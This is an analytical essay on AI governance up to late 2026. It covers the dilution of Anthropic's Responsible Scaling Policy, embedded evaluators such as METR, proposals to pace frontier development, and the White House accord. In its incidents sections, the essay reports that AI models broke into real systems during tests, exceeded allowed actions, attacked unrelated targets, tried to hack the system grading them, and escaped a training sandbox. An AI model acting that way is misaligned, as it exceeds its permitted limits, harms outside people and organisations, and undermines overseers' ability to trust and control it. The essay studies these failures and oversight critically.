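Setzer's mother and other parents had sued Character.AI over the deaths or self-harm of their children. The company said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators, including about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content filters work. That worry is broader than the one behind PIRG's toy tests, because a better filter would not resolve it.

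Teenagers could still use Character.AI's characters to make videos and stories. The company also introduced interactive stories, which users steer by making choices rather than chatting freely. It added new checks to estimate users' ages.

There is little public evidence of how this affected the teenagers. They could lie about their age or move to another chatbot, so a fall in their use of Character.AI would not show that they were better off. Losing a companion can also be painful, as some Replika users found when its policies changed in 2023. A useful study would have followed a group of teenagers from before Character.AI's change, including those who moved elsewhere.

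Adam's Law may encourage other companies to exclude minors too. An operator that excludes them must still check ages and explain publicly how it does so, but it avoids most of the law's other duties, including the audits and parental controls. That may be cheaper for a small company. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 partly because it might have shut minors out of these products, but the law he signed a year later gives companies a financial reason to exclude them.

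## Company promises to stop and the evaluators who check them

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before the six-month pause requested in the open letter would have ended. The policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models in circumstances it had defined in advance.

A company's promise to stop is a conditional pause. The company names a level of capability that would make a model dangerous, lists the safeguards that such a model would need, and promises not to go further until it has them. If it prepares the safeguards in time, it never has to stop. The pause starts when there is evidence that a model has reached the level and ends when the safeguards are ready, whereas the open letter fixed the length of the pause and was vague about the work to be done. People who disagree about how soon dangerous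 models will arrive can still accept the same rule. But under a voluntary policy, the company decides when a model has reached the level, even though a delay would hurt it.

### The promise of 2023

According to Anthropic (2026), the policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each a package of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need a stricter package. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and higher levels mostly blank, intending to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

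The pause followed from these rules. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities advanced faster than the company's safety procedures. On paper, this went further than the EU's AI Act, which does not expressly let officials stop training.

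The policy did have effects. To meet its third level, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, the company built classifiers. These programs screen users' requests and the model's answers, and block material on chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic's review of the policy's first two and a half years mentions no pause, which could mean that the safeguards were always ready in time or that the rule was never strict enough to require one.

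### The revision of 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI describe it as the policy's most significant update yet in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The main clauses compare as follows:

| | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If capabilities outrun safeguards | Anthropic temporarily pauses training of more powerful models | Anthropic makes no promise to pause alone |
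| Safeguards for each capability level | Requirements that Anthropic sets itself | Recommendations for the whole industry, plus a separate list that Anthropic will carry out whatever others do |
| The highest levels | Mostly undefined, for Anthropic to specify later | A task for companies and governments together |
| Future safety work | Safeguards must be ready before the company launches or trains certain models | A published roadmap of non-binding goals, with Anthropic grading its own progress |
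| Public account of the risks | Occasional reports | A Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions and, in certain circumstances, outside review |

Anthropic's first reason for the change was that capability levels had proved much harder to judge than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

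Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that clear evidence of danger would persuade governments to act, but the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Finally, no single company could put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. RAND, an American research institute, had judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was certain to comply, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

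The biology example also supports the opposite conclusion, because if a careful study takes longer than building the next model, a pause would let the study catch up. But a company pausing alone would hold back only its own models, the objection BCS raised against the open letter in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, so the company evidently considered this problem.

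The person who led the revision had pushed for it for about a year and defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post argues that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. It also concedes that people had easily come to believe the company was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, replied that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he still credited it for saying so openly, which he considered better than breaking the promise silently or rewriting it just before a release.

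The argument returned in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the revision in a list of nine complaints against Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list. Calvin also objected that the company had created a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how it uses its models internally. Dario Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and responded with his own list of costly decisions, including strict biological safeguards, support for California's AI safety law and a delay to a model called Mythos.

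Amodei's examples are evidence that the company will sometimes give up money for safety, but they do not replace the promise. A rule made in advance is useful because it removes a company's flexibility when stopping is expensive. The change is a plain case of dilution, since the demand shrank while the worry behind it remained. Anthropic may well be right that it could not have kept the promise, but in that case the promise offered less protection in 2023 than readers had reason to think.

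### Evaluators inside the companies

Without a binding promise, the public depends more on outsiders who can see what a company is doing. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced the first team, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should read this material and report their conclusions.

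Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Hugging Face was in early talks about a similar role, and its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

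OpenAI followed in mid-November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay.

These terms improve on earlier ones. METR published a review on 20 October under an agreement made before the announcement. Its staff worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

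METR has also secured the right to tell readers when a company has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend on the missing material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. A request for delay may be more harmful than it sounds, because a finding about one model loses much of its value once a more capable successor is in use.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, too small, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that such ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors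 act for a regulator.

Staff also move between the two organisations. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and announced he would join METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one member of METR's assessment team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. People who can evaluate frontier models have often worked for the companies or could, so a government inspectorate would have the same difficulty hiring independent evaluators.

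METR's lack of authority is a more serious weakness than its funding. It can publish a warning but cannot make Anthropic act on it, and it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. On funding, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

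### What the reviews found

METR does not seem to simply repeat what companies tell it. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI automating research. METR then updated its review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. An outside reviewer had thus pressed Anthropic to argue its case better, though doing so would not make a model safer.

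The October review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. METR staff also reported gaps in how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*.

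On 5 November METR published its first assessment based on deep access, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on it. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) summarized this as development running twice as fast as a year earlier, without saying that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

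The figure rests mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

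METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life".

Readers cannot check most of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could accelerate other developers.

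That is a respectable reason, since publishing methods for speeding up research would defeat the purpose of studying the dangers of faster research. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, which is one of the simplest tests of a company's priorities. METR had not reached a conclusion on that question.

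### When Anthropic met its own threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, whether the company has already observed the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) for August list an updated version of this threshold among the recent changes. A threshold is a weaker promise if the company can revise it while approaching it, whether the change makes it stricter or looser.

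In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company suspected was too high, but it also considered an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

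METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in February that it took precautions in uncertain cases. In August, when an estimate fell almost exactly on the threshold, the company said publicly that it was below it.

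People may disagree partly because some were measuring the total speedup and others only AI's contribution to it. If the overall pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, assuming the contributions simply add. A company could therefore be right that AI had not yet doubled its speed, and an outsider could also be right that progress had doubled.

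On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests but does not prove that METR's work influenced the statement.

Development continued, and Anthropic made the filing as part of preparing for its public share sale. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the sale went ahead nine days later. Anthropic has slowed some of its work, with a waiting period and a delayed training run, but the policy then in force no longer included a promise to pause. The conditional pause of 2023 had assumed that a company must respond to reaching a dangerous level, but by late 2026 reaching one had become something to disclose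 to investors.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The break-ins that led the EU to question OpenAI and Anthropic, including OpenAI's at Hugging Face, all happened during tests. Anthropic reported its three cases on 30 July. In those cases, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

Anthropic took about seven months to recognise one of its four cybersecurity incidents. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that it found the first three by scanning about 141,000 records of tests. That scan missed some records, and staff found the fourth incident, which dated from January, in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

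An independent overseer can cause the kind of harm it is looking for. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported an incident from a security exercise in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the exercise allowed and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

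In response, the UK institute stopped allowing internet access as a standard part of such tests. METR carried out a brief independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about it to the US Senate at the end of September. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR and announced changes to its security and its alignment work.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, gives three causes: poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both model faults in earlier system cards, the reports that accompany its models. It had therefore found the faults in testing but continued development without sufficiently fixing them.

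Anthropic's first explanation to lawmakers was also too favorable to the company. Calvin's list includes a letter to Congress that described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that position, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

The incidents are indirect evidence of what Claude would do for an ordinary customer, because the testers had switched off the security safeguards that come with released models. A halt to release would have prevented none of these cases, since the harm came from testing. A training pause could have reduced the danger only by keeping more capable models from being tested.

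### How far oversight was in control

The record partly supports the claim that AI assistants can be controlled without being halted. METR obtained evidence that no outsider had seen before, Anthropic corrected some of its public statements, and the UK institute changed a dangerous practice, while millions of people kept using the assistants. Italian regulators suspended a service for four weeks and learned much less about the model behind it.

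METR judged the risk low mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. Oversight measured that limit but did not create it, and Anthropic is working to remove it, perhaps twice as fast as before. The evidence therefore supports continuing with the July 2026 models far more strongly than continuing with their successors. METR's verdict on the July models and automated research appeared almost four months later, and by then Anthropic was relying on expectations about future models.

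In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that outside checks on AI companies would give the public grounds to demand a slowdown. He thinks that even holding progress at its present pace could be a win, but doubts that the political will can form while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". He also thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face one partly through luck. In his view, companies would need legal protection to agree on a slowdown, because such an agreement could currently break competition law.

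Even very good evaluators of this kind would not examine many of the worries of 2023. METR plans to spend its new money on models' autonomous abilities, recursive self-improvement, monitoring, risk assessments and incidents, among other things. That work is relevant to whether a company could lose control of a model, but it would not measure how often an assistant gives patients false advice or how talking to one for two hours a day affects a teenager.

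## The 2026 proposals to slow development without stopping it

Evaluators can report how fast an AI company is moving, but they cannot make it slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He published a second part, with proposals for legislation, on 30 November. Other AI leaders voiced support, but VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *AI leaders beg* that the eleven weeks after the first essay had brought "no new laws, no real enforcement".

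### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too primitive for anyone to learn much from them about later dangers. Two developments persuaded him that slowing down makes sense now.

Amodei's first reason was speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process could become too fast for people to understand and control the results. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which gives this reason some support.

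The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

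He believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those faults directly. He also wanted to give the public more time to decide how society should use AI. AI companies already employ people to work on alignment, but nobody has a comparable job organising the public debate.

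His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside assessors ongoing access, so that somebody could verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, draws attention to his admission that, in Anthropic's own long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".
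- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some kinds of agreement are legally difficult for competitors, so governments would have to help.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

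### From an essay to a draft for Congress

In the second essay, Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a halt: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. These reasons mostly support his claim that a halt is undesirable, and do less to show that it is "infeasible", as he also claimed.

His five principles for legislation would give the government much more power. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes most of the details. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could also block a model's release, internal use or even training if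 the risk to the public were unacceptable, provided it followed a defined procedure.

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and would rather pause first and negotiate afterwards. He supports the power to block models, but expects officials to face disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. Anthropic's experience supports that expectation, since it struggled to tell whether its models had reached the dangerous levels it defined in 2023. Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than risk.

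Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points for frontier models, but he is open to federal law overriding state law on more ordinary matters, including child safety. A federal law written that way could displace California's rules for companion chatbots, even though Congress meant it to address a different danger.

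### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic adopted two delays of its own. Under one, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. As worded, the restriction still allows staff to use the new model for safety research.

The other delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage of training. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection for the model's weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks very substantial because the leading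 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause changed. StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, is a forum post quoting the announcement. One commenter there asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that announcing a fake pause would be reckless because an employee could expose it.

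METR's embedded staff could help settle the question by comparing how Anthropic used its computers before and during the delay. But Anthropic dropped an earlier plan for METR to check how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. That check would have produced evidence close to what the staff would need.

### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei's most specific legislative proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he describes as a spectrum. At one end, AI models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without any human understanding what is happening. He thinks AI cannot yet do this but may soon be able to, and that no company should let it.

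The law would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest he proposes for the law.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants AI companies to stop, calculates the total delay that 14-day waits would add. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, and that all progress ceases during each wait. The total is 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months. On the same assumptions, the proposed law would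 add between 6 × 60 = 360 and 6 × 90 = 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half. Adding the six-week pretraining delay to Anthropic's 84 days gives 18 weeks.

These totals are probably too high, as Häggström intended. He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate, and research would not really stop during the wait, because the company could keep using its previous model.

Suppose a new model would make a company's research 20% faster, but the company has to wait 60 days before using it. During the wait, it completes 60 days' worth of work instead of 72. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 12 days' worth in 10 days, so the 60-day wait delays its research by 10 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait would delay it by 30 days.

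Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Lifland used his group's modelling to estimate the delay to two earlier milestones:

| Measure | Simple sum over six generations | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
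|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 84 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 360 to 540 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60) |

The two sets of estimates do not confirm each other, since both depend on the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland's figures are also medians from wide ranges. They are based on a legal wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's suggested wording would cover only "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many modest upgrades.

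The six-week pretraining delay has even less effect in this modelling. Lifland's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

By these estimates, Amodei's proposed wait would not provide the "extra year or two" he wanted. A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about twice that long, so by rough extrapolation, a one-year delay would require a wait of at least six months. The proposal would allow an agency to impose a wait of that length. The initial 60 to 90 days seems too short to achieve the rule's purpose and looks more like a way to establish the rule.

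A wait could also give evaluators time to examine a model before it starts work on its successor. Fourteen days is very little time for that, and even 90 may be too few. METR's assessment of the risks from automated research at Anthropic appeared almost four months after the date of the models it covered. Lifland sees some value in a 14-day wait as practice, and a company that has tried a short wait will know more about how to carry out a long one.

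### OpenAI's limits and the other companies

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day of Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed it. The proposal calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also supports limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people. Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

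Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies should agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that those limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also proposed that a company should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But Altman and Brockman did not specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

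They favoured measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The score makes models easier to compare, but it measures danger only indirectly. Two models that predict text equally well can behave very differently, depending on their later training and the tools their makers give them. A limit on perplexity would therefore need to be paired with separate tests of behaviour.

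In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on educational technology, called the whole proposal a fancy way of saying no limits at all. He has a point about the present text, since the limit has no starting value and companies can loosen it, so it does not yet restrict anybody. It could become a real limit if somebody filled in the missing parts.

In September, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Unlike Anthropic's delay, this pause was a reaction to a failure, and OpenAI said it came "at a real competitive cost".

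Other leaders took less specific positions:

- Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to ensure that humans always control AI.
- Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation".
- Elon Musk replied to Amodei's September essay that he was right.
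- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

Hassabis and Suleyman supported control and regulation, which a government could provide without slowing development. Altman's position was closer to Amodei's. He said in September that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because safety work requires significant tradeoffs that are worth making.

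VandeHei and Allen relay reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think the companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to go further than a slowdown and stop training new models entirely.

### An accord without a speed limit

The only document that nearly all these companies signed does not limit their speed. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

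1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

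The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Zuckerberg could sign without changing his mind about a slowdown, because a company can complete all four layers and still train its next model as fast as it likes.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models broke into other organisations' computers. The accord's second and fourth layers are meant to catch that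 kind of failure, but they depend on the same executives and their boards.

As of early December, none of the pacing proposals was legally binding. Anthropic could end its 14-day wait or start its delayed training run whenever it chose. The legally required wait and the government's power to block models had only been proposed to Congress, and OpenAI's thresholds had only been proposed to other companies. Existing laws in Europe and California require some disclosure and risk management but do not set a speed for development.

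### Too little, or a reason to keep racing

Häggström's main objection is that the numbers are small. After the first essay, he compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the driver ought to stop. After the second, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He also objected that Anthropic would not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors had to. He thought a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do.

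Mowshowitz is more sympathetic to the legislation but doubts the strategy behind it. Amodei says that Anthropic leads a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices spread because employees and customers reward them. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic also leads its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that this harm outweighs the benefit if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate.

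RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gave the best short defence of Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose the chance of a good result is 80% if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a less careful company does. If Anthropic stops and the others carry on, that chance falls by 20 percentage points.

The figures are only illustrative, and the argument assumes that Anthropic is that much safer than its rivals and that stopping would not persuade anyone else to slow down. Anthropic has an interest in believing both. Häggström is among those who want companies to stop unilaterally in order to raise the alarm. If a leading company's halt would make governments act, RogerDearnaley's comparison leaves out the most important effect of stopping.

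The defence also works better against a permanent stop than against a longer wait. Amodei himself writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that the gaps between American companies are often smaller. A 60-day wait might fit within those gaps if it delayed progress by much less than 60 days. Anthropic could test this by gradually extending its own experiment beyond 14 days.

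### Who would pay for the rules

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep competitors out. He argued that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot.

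His argument applies differently to different parts of the plan. Licensed tests, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost money however small the company is. The waiting period mainly causes delays, and only for companies that use very capable new models to build better ones. A start-up adapting a small model to read invoices would not normally do that.

Much therefore depends on who counts as a frontier company. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for covering models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the figure the EU also uses to presume systemic risk. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his view that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that a fixed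 threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Lawmakers could raise the threshold regularly, but they would then have to accept some risk from smaller models. Safety advocates worry about these models too, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has also asked why the companies need Washington's permission to slow down. They evidently do not need it for short delays, since OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training without a law. But competition law may forbid rivals to agree on a joint slowdown, and a company acting alone has no assurance that the others will wait.

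The companies' commercial interests are another reason for suspicion. Amodei published his second essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day the essay appeared, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. This suggests that investors did not see the announced delays as a serious threat to profits, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. In late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, though Altman had postponed its own share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

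A training pause can also benefit a company that already has a popular product. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) pointed out in June that Anthropic's revenue would continue while its competitors' development stopped. OpenAI would benefit in the same way. To a lesser extent, any rule that slowed everyone equally would also tend to keep the current leaders ahead. The danger is still real, but this is a good reason to have people outside the companies write the thresholds and decide how long the wait should be.

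### The Chinese objection

China's government rejected the September proposals as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports these reactions and Trump's objection that slowing down would let China catch up.

The two governments are unlikely to both be entirely right, since a slowdown that applied only to American companies would narrow their lead, not hold China back. But the Chinese complaint makes more sense in light of Amodei's whole plan. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while it seeks China's cooperation. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three bills on chip controls. To the Chinese government,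 this can look like an offer to slow down together after America has secured its lead.

Amodei answers that an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI would be dangerous in itself, so America should coordinate without giving up its advantage. That may be a coherent American policy, but it gives China little reason to agree. The two governments have taken a smaller step, which Amodei welcomed, with a US plan for a hotline on which they can report AI incidents to each other. This does not require either country to slow down.

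### A weaker pause or a different policy

In a remark quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. He said pacing means not disabling the brakes, and not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour, at least until somebody can turn the engine off.

On this account, pacing is a different policy from a pause. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month halt to training, after which development would resume. A waiting period applies to each new model and has no end date, so it could in principle restrain development for much longer. It also addresses AI improving AI, which had barely begun in 2023. Amodei never supported the pause proposed in 2023, so for him pacing is a move towards caution rather than a retreat from a stricter position.

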